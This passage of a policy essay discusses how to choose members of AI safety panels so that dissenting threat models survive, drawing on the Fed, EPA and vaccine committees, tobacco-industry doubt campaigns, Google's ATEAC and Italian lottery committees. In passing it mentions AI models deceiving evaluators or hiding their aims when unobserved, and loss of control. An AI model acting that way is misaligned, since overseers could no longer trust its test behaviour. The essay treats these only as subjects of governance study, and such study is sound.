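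Trump could still influence the Fed through ordinary vacancies. When another governor resigned early, he chose Stephen Miran, the chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, who took unpaid leave from that job instead of resigning. At his first meeting, in September 2025, Miran cast the only vote for a half-point cut. Measured by dissents, his appointment made the committee more diverse, but the view it added was the president's own, and dissent is much less risky for a member who agrees with whoever appointed them.

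In December 2025, Trump wrote, "Anybody that disagrees with me will never be the Fed Chairman." A president can favor like-minded people, just as a committee that chooses its own members can, and he has a larger field of candidates in which to find them.

The pressure also reached people already in office. Long terms can protect members' seats, but they don't protect members from other government action, such as the threat of prosecution. In January 2026 the chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for punishing the Fed for its decisions on interest rates.

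### A conflict rule that kept out academics

A government can also reshape a panel by changing who is eligible. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists could not advise the agency independently while it paid for their work, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

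The worry had some basis, since people dislike offending whoever pays for their research. But the rule mainly affected university scientists, because the EPA is a major funder of pollution research. Some researchers had to choose between their grant and their committee seat. The rule exempted people at state, tribal and local agencies, and it did not bar employees of the industries the EPA regulates.

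In 2018 the agency also dismissed a group of specialists who were helping to review the limit on fine-particle air pollution. They met the next year without the agency's support and concluded that the limit did not protect public health. Most of the official committee advised keeping it. The agency kept the limit in 2020, and a new administration tightened it in 2024. The evidence had grown by then, but the disagreement in 2019 shows how much the advice could depend on which scientists were chosen to give it.

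A federal judge struck down the grant rule in February 2020 because the EPA had not properly explained it, and the agency dropped it. In March 2021 the next administration dismissed the members of two of the agency's main science committees, more than forty people, without waiting for their terms to expire, and invited new applications. It said this would restore the committees' integrity, a reason the previous administration could also have given for its own removals.

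AI panels could have the same trouble with conflict rules. A panel that disqualified candidates with any link to an AI company might lose most of the people who understand how developers build the largest models. A panel that disqualified candidates with grants from donors who worry about catastrophe might lose many specialists in loss of control. Both rules would sound neutral but exclude more people from some schools of thought than from others, so anyone proposing a conflict rule should first work out whom it would exclude from the present candidate pool.

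### "Fairly balanced" in court

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and in terms of the work they have to do. Their advice must also be free of inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or any special interest. The law does not cover the UN, EU or California panels, or private arrangements such as Anthropic's trust.

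For years it was unclear whether judges could enforce the balance requirement. In 1989 consumer groups complained that nobody represented consumers on a committee about microbes in food. The appeals court in Washington ruled against them, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law gave courts no usable standard for deciding which points of view had to be represented, and the other thought the committee was balanced enough. The third judge would have ruled for the consumer groups.

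A committee on food safety could have separate seats for farmers, cooks and allergy sufferers, and a judge has no obvious way to decide where the list should stop. The choice would be harder in AI safety, because experts disagree about whether some of the rival views deserve to be taken seriously.

Courts have since become more willing to act, at least when the imbalance is obvious. In 2020 two federal appeals courts, in cases about the EPA's grant rule, held that judges could review whether committees were balanced. Later that year a judge found that a presidential commission on policing broke the law because all its members came from law enforcement. He did not add any members, and he eventually allowed the commission's report to be published with a notice that the commission had violated the law.

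A case over the vaccine committee led to a stronger ruling. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the appointments of thirteen members Kennedy had chosen, along with the committee's votes and the shorter list of childhood vaccines. He found that the government had probably violated the balance requirement, and that only six of the fifteen members then serving seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The order was preliminary and came nine months after the dismissals.

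These cases suggest that courts can stop a government from filling a committee with one interest group, or with people who know little about the subject. Courts are much less likely to help the only qualified defender of an unpopular threat model. A court could see that a panel on AI had no computer scientists, but it would have far more trouble seeing that all the computer scientists on a panel made the same assumption.

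### Slow narrowing and sudden replacement

Self-selection can narrow a panel's range of views much more slowly than government appointment can. Suppose a self-selecting panel has ten members with staggered six-year terms, two of them from a smaller school of thought, and chooses newcomers from that school only 4% of the time. The expected number of members from the smaller school falls from two to about 1.2 after three years and 0.4 after six. This can happen without any dismissals, and each appointment can look reasonable. Kennedy dismissed every member of a larger committee in a day, but people noticed, and those who objected could publish rival advice or go to court.

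Changes of government can keep a panel varied if each government fills only the seats that fall vacant. In Alon and colleagues' model, a minister at 0.25 on the scale of opinion appoints somebody from the upper half only when both candidates come from there, which happens a quarter of the time. If he alternates with a minister at 0.75, and both fill only vacancies, about half the panel will come from each side over the long run. If each dismisses everybody on taking office, the panel will swing from three-quarters on one side to three-quarters on the other, and few members will stay long enough to learn the job.

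Self-selection therefore gives a panel more protection from a government or company that wants different advice, but outside appointment works better when members have stopped looking beyond their own circle. Under either method, people with a dissenting threat model may be left out if whoever chooses the members rejects that model. A government may also have its own interests in AI as an investor, buyer or military power, which may lead it to favour the same views as the companies.

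The terms on the new AI panels are not staggered, so the panels lack one of the usual defences against sudden replacement. The UN panel's forty terms all end in February 2029, and the EU panel's initial terms end in mid-2028. Each appointing authority could then replace every member without dismissing anyone.

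## How should an AI safety panel be composed to keep dissenting threat models?

An AI safety panel has the best chance of keeping dissenting threat models if it combines several appointment rules, because the rules fail in different ways. A lottery can miss a rare view by chance, while a reserved seat can go to someone who only pretends to hold the view. But no set of rules can give a seat to everyone who disagrees with the majority, so the panel's designers first have to decide which dissents deserve one.

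### Which dissents deserve a seat?

Four tests would keep out most empty objections without requiring dissenters to prove that they are right:

- They can describe a causal path, step by step, from an AI system to serious harm.
- They can name evidence that would change their minds.
- Several competent people defend the view, and they don't all depend on the same funder.
- Its defenders disclose who pays them.

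The idea that people will gradually hand over decisions to AI would pass this test. Its defenders can describe each step, from competitive pressure to lost bargaining power. They might agree to drop the idea if organisations that had delegated heavily still found it easy to take decisions back. This evidence may be slow to arrive, but they only have to specify it in advance. The test would exclude the argument that AI will ruin us because powerful technologies always do.

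Sceptics should also have to describe a causal path and name the evidence that would count against their view. LeCun's expectation that defensive AI will keep up with attacks meets both tests, because it explains how the world would stay safe and a long run of successful attacks would count against it. "Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" fails the first test because it describes no causal path. The majority should also have to name the evidence that would change its mind.

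Sitting members shouldn't apply the tests alone, because people find gaps in an argument more easily when they dislike its conclusion. A small outside jury could apply them, deciding only whether a view passes, not which view is best.

### Doubt for sale

The tobacco industry is the best-known source of manufactured doubt. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the major American tobacco companies met to plan a response. According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and published a statement of their commitment to public health. The committee's first head, Clarence Cook Little, was a leading researcher who publicly doubted the evidence.

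Little was competent, and the organisation's name made it fairly clear who was funding it. A panel that checked only credentials and funding might therefore have given him a seat. He would have found the other two tests harder to pass. The industry mostly argued that the case against cigarettes was unproven, and it kept denying the harm for decades as the evidence grew, so it is hard to say what would have changed its position.

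The tobacco industry later hid its involvement better. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes how tobacco companies relied on supposedly independent third parties, such as a research centre they created in the 1980s to mislead the public about passive smoking. Disclosure therefore has to cover the funders of a candidate's institute as well as the candidate's own employer.

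Philosophers of science have tried to define this kind of harmful dissent. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) proposed a set of conditions, and *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) applies them to research disputing that tobacco causes cancer. Wrongly rejecting that link would cost many lives, and the research broke accepted standards and protected producers' profits at the expense of public health. Critics replied that these conditions miss other harmful dissent, such as the denial that HIV causes AIDS, which works against drug companies' financial interests.

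Miller therefore considers whether a view came from a legitimate process, whether it spreads the risks of error fairly, and whether its standards of evidence could ever produce an unwelcome answer. He gives the example of an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybirds. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that had eaten it were dead. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. An AI company could similarly end each test for deception just before the point where earlier models had started to deceive.

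Fairness is harder to judge in AI safety, because experts disagree about which error would be worse. Someone who fears loss of control thinks that a hasty release endangers everyone, while a sceptic may think that delay will cause deaths by holding back new medicines. In such cases, Miller would follow the view that is more likely to rest on knowledge. A view is more likely to do so if the people who share it have varied backgrounds, reached it by varied methods, and mean the same things by the same words.

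AI safety experts agree far less than that, and a majority that followed this advice would probably decide that its own view was the one based on knowledge. Judging how dissenters argue is safer than judging whether they are right. Some exclusion is still necessary. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, argues that leaving harmful dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous.

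### False balance

Even a dissent that deserves a hearing can get too much weight. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes an American expert committee that studied tobacco products that might be less harmful. Philip Morris pointed out that Canada's expert committees had included industry scientists, and stressed that everyone with a stake in the outcome should be involved. The committee invited the tobacco companies to share information, thereby treating the industry and the health profession as two legitimate sides it had to mediate between. The companies were satisfied with the committee's report.

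A company can benefit greatly from access to a panel even if it wins no arguments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses a tobacco company's 1989 planning document, which shows that the companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew to be ineffective, partly to gain credibility with governments. An AI safety panel can limit this benefit by hearing companies as witnesses, who answer questions but don't vote or draft. The panel also shouldn't give two sides equal numbers just because there are two of them, since a six-to-six split suggests to the public that experts are evenly divided. One dissenter among twelve members can be enough to make the others answer an argument.

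The American government handled a divided field differently when it chose the committee for its 1964 report on smoking. The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, asked eight organisations, including the tobacco industry's lobby, the Tobacco Institute, to nominate members. In an interview for the LBJ Library (1990), Guthrie, a former health official, recalled that both sides could "blackball anyone they wished". According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, all ten members had to have never taken a stand on tobacco. They reviewed more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry would have found it hard to call the members biased because it had helped to vet them.

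This method would work badly for AI safety. The smoking committee needed people who could weigh a large body of evidence, and plenty of able doctors and statisticians had never taken sides. But most people who know a lot about AI risk have discussed it publicly, and those with dissenting threat models have often said the most, so they would be the first excluded if every camp had a veto.

The 1964 committee had no members from psychology or the social sciences, and it decided that smoking was a habit, not an addiction. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to limited knowledge of nicotine and disagreement about what addiction meant, so a psychologist might not have changed the decision. But no Surgeon General's report declared nicotine addictive until 1988.

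### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members included a philosopher, a privacy researcher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year to consider problems such as facial recognition.

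Four days later the privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he had declined the invitation. The next day Google employees launched a petition to remove James, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). They objected to her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment, and nearly 2,500 signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

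The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, a member, thought this was a loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls that Google wanted forceful people who would say exactly what they thought but could also listen and change their minds. The council was going to spend a day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. Bryson believed everyone would be less safe without that meeting, including the disadvantaged groups whose interests the protesters had cited.

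Google's way of choosing the council made a dispute more likely. It published no selection criteria with the announcement, so outsiders could only guess why James was there, and it told members late who their colleagues would be. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that Google had favoured her for the sake of "viewpoint diversity". But a council can have a wide range of political opinions without a wide range of threat models. Under the four tests, James would have had to explain which danger from AI she understood and the others might miss. Nobody required that explanation, though she might have had a good one, since face recognition raises hard questions about policing and national security.

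Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company's first appointments can decide whether its board survives. They suggest leaving these appointments to a special formation committee with enough time and expertise. Such a committee could also publish its criteria and a provisional list of members, then invite objections for a month before confirming anyone.

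It should consider only objections based on the criteria or on misconduct. Otherwise a campaign could use that month to get rid of anyone unpopular, including the person whose warning the company least wants to hear. The company should also give up the power to dissolve the panel at will, so that the other seven members don't lose their seats in a dispute over one.

### Three appointing authorities

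Suppose three authorities, such as a government, a national academy and a group of civil society organisations, each appoint four members of a twelve-seat AI safety panel. No authority alone can appoint the seven members needed for a majority.

A dissenter also gets three chances of a seat. Suppose each authority has a 60% chance of refusing to appoint anyone with a particular view. All three will refuse only 22% of the time if they decide independently, but 60% of the time if they all follow the same researcher's advice. The overlap between today's AI panels suggests that this could easily happen, so the authorities should not share advisers or shortlists.

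The Federal Reserve provides some evidence that separate appointers add variety, since its governors and Reserve Bank presidents have tended to dissent in opposite directions. But three authorities can also make a deal, and any two that cooperate control eight seats.

The panel could be one of the three authorities. Sitting members would then fill four seats, and the two outside authorities would fill the other eight. This would keep some advantages of self-selection while making it hard for one school of thought to maintain its majority.

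### Staggered terms

Staggered terms slow a takeover. If members of the twelve-seat panel serve six years, two seats fall vacant each year. Even somebody who controlled all three authorities would need until the fourth year to replace seven members. If the authorities take turns filling vacancies, two of them acting together would need until the fifth or sixth year. Many countries would hold an election before then.

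Members shouldn't be able to serve a second term, because the hope of reappointment gives them a reason to please whoever decides on it. They may still hope for a job at an AI company, but a waiting period before they can take one would discourage this. But a one-term limit also means the panel loses its most experienced people on a fixed date, however good they are.

None of this helps if somebody can dismiss members early, as happened to the American vaccine committee in 2025. Schuett and colleagues think removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct. Nobody should be able to remove a member for a decision on the substance of a case.

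Six years is also a long time in AI. Somebody who joined a panel in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, would be leaving only now. Three-year terms with four vacancies a year would bring in more current knowledge, but someone who controlled all the appointments could then replace seven members in two years instead of four.

### Drawing lots

Choosing members by lot gives people who hold a minority view a chance of a seat that a hostile selector cannot remove, as long as they are in the pool. One of the three authorities might draw its four members by lot, or the panel might fill all twelve seats that way. The table shows the chances for a large pool.

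| Share of the pool with the view | At least one of 4 seats | At least one of 12 seats | At least two of 12 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 12% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% | 73% |

A second member who shares a dissenting view matters because colleagues can easily dismiss a single dissenter as a crank. If twelve members are chosen at random, a view held by a fifth of the pool will usually get at least two seats, but a view held by one person in twenty will probably get none.

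Staggered terms can prolong the absence of a view that was left off the panel by chance. If one authority fills a single seat by lot every 18 months, and a fifth of the pool holds the missing view, it will take five draws on average, or seven and a half years, to seat someone who holds it.

Italy has tried using lotteries to choose members of the committees that decide who qualifies as a professor. Before 2008, academics in each field elected four of a committee's five members, and some agreed to serve in return for future favours. After a reform, they elected twelve people and the ministry drew four of them at random. *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2017) compared 664 competitions at four large universities before and after the change. Connections to a committee member became less valuable, but insiders kept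 their advantage, and the quality of candidates' research did not clearly count for more.

Since 2012 Italy has drawn committees from professors who volunteer and have a strong enough publication record. No two members may come from the same university, and large fields have quotas for their main specialities. In *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, Makany and Zinovyeva (2026) found that committees with better-published members chose candidates whose work later received more citations. Other members also put more effort into their reports when they served with better-published colleagues.

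However, serving on a committee reduced members' output by about a fifth of a normal year's publications. The best researchers in small teams lost the most, and better-published members were less likely to volunteer again. People with dissenting threat models probably often work in small teams, so an AI safety panel that doesn't pay properly for their time may lose them first. Requiring a minimum number of publications would also favour the fields that attract the most funding. Whoever draws up the pool should accept other evidence of competence, such as experience running the institutions that a threat model concerns.

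### Reserving seats for threat models

Reserving seats for missing threat models avoids the luck of a lottery. Once a year, an outside reviewer could list the threat models that pass the four tests but have no defender on the panel. The next vacancy would go to a defender of the best-supported one. In the twelve-seat example, a missing view could be represented within about a year, instead of the seven and a half years a lottery might take. Limiting these reservations to two seats at a time would leave ten for people chosen on other grounds. If several views were missing, their defenders would have to take turns.

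Morse and colleagues proposed something similar for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Some experts would hold positions linked to subjects, such as AI risk or the effects of AI on the economy, while generalists would combine the findings into a report. But assigning positions by subject doesn't ensure that a particular threat model is represented, because the expert on economic effects might well think that the threat model of a gradual handover of decisions to AI is nonsense.

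Reserved seats are easy to game, because the majority could pick the weakest defender of a view it dislikes and then cite her poor arguments as a reason to ignore the view. To prevent this, the people who already work on the threat model should draw up a shortlist, and a lottery could choose from it. An ambitious candidate might also claim to hold a neglected view just to get a seat. Requiring published work or other evidence that the candidate held the view before the seat was announced would catch most false claims.

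A company might also sponsor a view that suits it, much as tobacco companies created friendly research centres. An AI developer that wanted to avoid tests of its models could fund several academics who argue that the danger comes entirely from users. They might be sincere and competent, and their view might deserve a hearing, but the panel shouldn't reserve a seat for them unless someone without such funding also defends it.

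Finally, a large school of thought could split its own view into five labelled threat models and claim a seat for each. The reviewer would have to check whether the models differ in their causal paths and in the evidence that would count against them.

A member who holds a seat reserved for a dissenting view should keep it until her term ends, even if she changes her mind. Taking it away would reward stubbornness. The outside reviewer can reserve another seat for the view she abandoned if someone competent still defends it.

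### Open nominations and outside review

Open nominations help selectors find people they don't already know. The smoking committee's eight nominating organisations included opponents of tobacco as well as the industry, and the UN's AI panel had far more applicants than seats. But a long list of applicants proves little if the selectors then choose people they already know of. Some critics may also not apply because they expect to be rejected.

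Selectors could address both problems by publishing, after each round, how many nominees and shortlisted candidates worked on each threat model. If 30 of 300 nominees worked mainly on the gradual handover of decisions, and none reached the shortlist, the selectors would have to explain why. If nobody with that view applied, they could ask some of its defenders why they hadn't. Candidates could choose whether to have their names published, since a failed application might embarrass them.

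An outside review of the panel's range of views could catch what the selectors miss. Such reviews usually check members' sex, age, university and country. *Is the panel fair?* (2024) instead uses network analysis to look for hidden links, such as joint papers and shared employers, between members of the panels that assess Italian research. Members were much more closely connected on two panels appointed by a government agency than on a third chosen at random.

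A reviewer could also compare an AI safety panel with panels drawn at random from the candidate pool. If a panel of twelve had more joint papers between its members than 990 out of 1,000 random panels of the same size, its appointing authorities should explain why. But joint papers are only a rough guide to whether members agree about AI risk, so the reviewer should also ask them privately how they rank the main threat models.

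A review can fail if the reviewers belong to the same circle as the panel, or if nobody has to act on it. Linking the review to reserved seats would give it some force, since its findings would determine who was eligible for the next vacancy. Because this would give the reviewer real power over the panel, the reviewer should also serve a single term and have no say over the other seats.

### What a dissenter needs after joining

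A seat on the panel is of little use to a dissenter who can't put her argument to the public. Any member should therefore have the right to publish a signed minority report alongside the main one. The majority should have to answer it in writing, and both sides should have the same deadline and help from the same staff. Britain's CERRIE panel on radiation might have ended on better terms with its two dissenters if it had agreed on such rules at the start.

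Morse and colleagues suggested a milder norm, under which the UN panel would include all credible positions in its main report. This would help readers see how uncertain the experts are. But if the majority decides which positions are credible and summarises each one, a dissenter may hardly recognise her own argument. A signed report lets her make it in her own words and makes her responsible for them, which should discourage anyone from dissenting just to attract attention.

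Before members discuss how likely a danger is, they should agree on exactly what they are estimating, or they may give numbers for different events. Each member should then privately write down an estimate and the reasons for it. This makes it harder for the first speaker to influence everyone else, and it brings out facts that only one member knows. The panel should publish the spread of estimates, not just a summary. Suppose eleven members give a danger a 1% chance over ten years and the twelfth gives it 30%. A reader who saw only the median, 1%, would not know that one member thought the danger much more likely.

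Dissenters also need money to gather evidence. If the panel will investigate a member's idea only after she wins a vote, she can't get the evidence that might persuade the others. The panel could set aside a tenth of its research budget for studies that any two members request. Some of the money would go to bad ideas, but a study can also show that an idea is bad, as COMARE's comparison did with the CERRIE dissenters' figures.

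The panel's funding shouldn't come directly from the company under review. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use funding as leverage, and note that Meta funds the Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. Information from a company can also be biased, since managers may leave out bad news or bury it in long documents, so dissenters should be able to question employees and hire outside experts themselves.

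In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. Someone who fears loss of control and a sceptic could design a test of whether a model hides its aims when it thinks nobody is watching. They would have to agree on what counts as hiding and how often it must happen to worry the sceptic. Agreeing on a test is much harder for dangers that develop slowly. Months of structured discussion about AI risk have also hardly brought opposing experts closer together. A joint study can still be useful even if it only identifies where they disagree.

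A panel whose last real dissenter has left could assign somebody to argue her case, though that is only a partial substitute.

### A register of rejected threat models

Panels forget ideas when the people who defended them leave. A public register would list every threat model that passed the four tests but that the majority rejected or ranked low, with a date for looking at it again. An entry might look like this:

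| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Organisations hand over decisions to AI, one sensible step at a time, until people have nothing left to bargain with |
| Decision | Ranked low by nine votes to three in December 2026 |
| Main reason | Organisations still seem able to take decisions back |
| Evidence that would reopen it | Two large public bodies try to stop using an AI system and can't |
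| Defender | A member or outside expert who agrees to watch for that evidence |
| Next review | December 2028 |

The next panel could then see why its predecessors rejected the idea and check whether their reason still held. If the 1964 smoking committee had recorded what evidence would make it call nicotine addictive, its successors would have had a reason to look for that evidence long before 1988.

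Members could end up renewing each rejection on the register without reading it. To prevent this, people who did not vote on the original decision should do the review, which staggered terms make easier. Outsiders should be able to ask for an early review when the specified evidence appears. An idea could leave the register if no one competent defends it in two consecutive reviews, so that the panel doesn't spend all its time on old arguments.

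Some entries might help people cause harm, for example by describing an unusual route to a biological weapon. The panel could keep the details confidential and publish only the date of the next review.

### Bodies that hold power

Members of a body that can stop the release of an AI model should share its commitment to preventing catastrophes, whatever their threat models. Unlike an advisory panel, which can publish conflicting opinions and leave the choice to others, such a body has to decide, sometimes within days. It also has to stay loyal to its purpose while the company is losing money. A sceptic who thinks most warnings are exaggerated could serve on it, but someone who thinks the body shouldn't exist could not.

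A lottery suits a deciding body less well than an advisory panel, because one badly prepared member may cast the deciding vote. Self-selection is easier to defend in a deciding body, because it protects the body from investors and helps preserve its purpose. But on a board of five, like Anthropic's trust, three members can control every appointment, so an outside authority could fill one or two seats. Single terms of several years would protect a dissenter much better than annual renewal by colleagues. They would also give the majority longer to shape the board, and Moisson and Tirole found that long tenures encourage entrenchment. This is another reason to keep some seats outside the majority's control.

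The voting rule matters more on a body that makes binding decisions than on an advisory panel. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, but the effect of inaction depends on the company's default. Suppose a twelve-member body needs eight votes to decide anything, so five members can block a decision. Blocking lets a model go on sale if the company can sell it unless the body objects, but holds it back if the company needs the body's approval. The body must also be able to call an emergency meeting without waiting for the company to ask.

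A smaller power might protect dissenting threat models while still letting the panel make decisions. Any member could delay each AI model's release once, for two weeks, while outside experts examined a danger that the others had dismissed. The majority would then decide. A company under pressure from competitors would dislike even two weeks, and a member might use the delay to bargain over something else, so she should have to state her reason in writing and name the evidence she wanted.

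Without powers like these, resignation may be the only way for members to make a company listen. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Their resignations drew public attention to the drones but left Axon without most of the people who had been willing to object.

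A deciding body can't always publish its disagreements immediately, because they may involve trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. It could send signed dissents right away to a separate advisory panel with a wider range of views, and publish them after a fixed delay. The advisory panel would keep the register of dissents, and the deciding body would have to answer the panel's warnings in writing before each major release.
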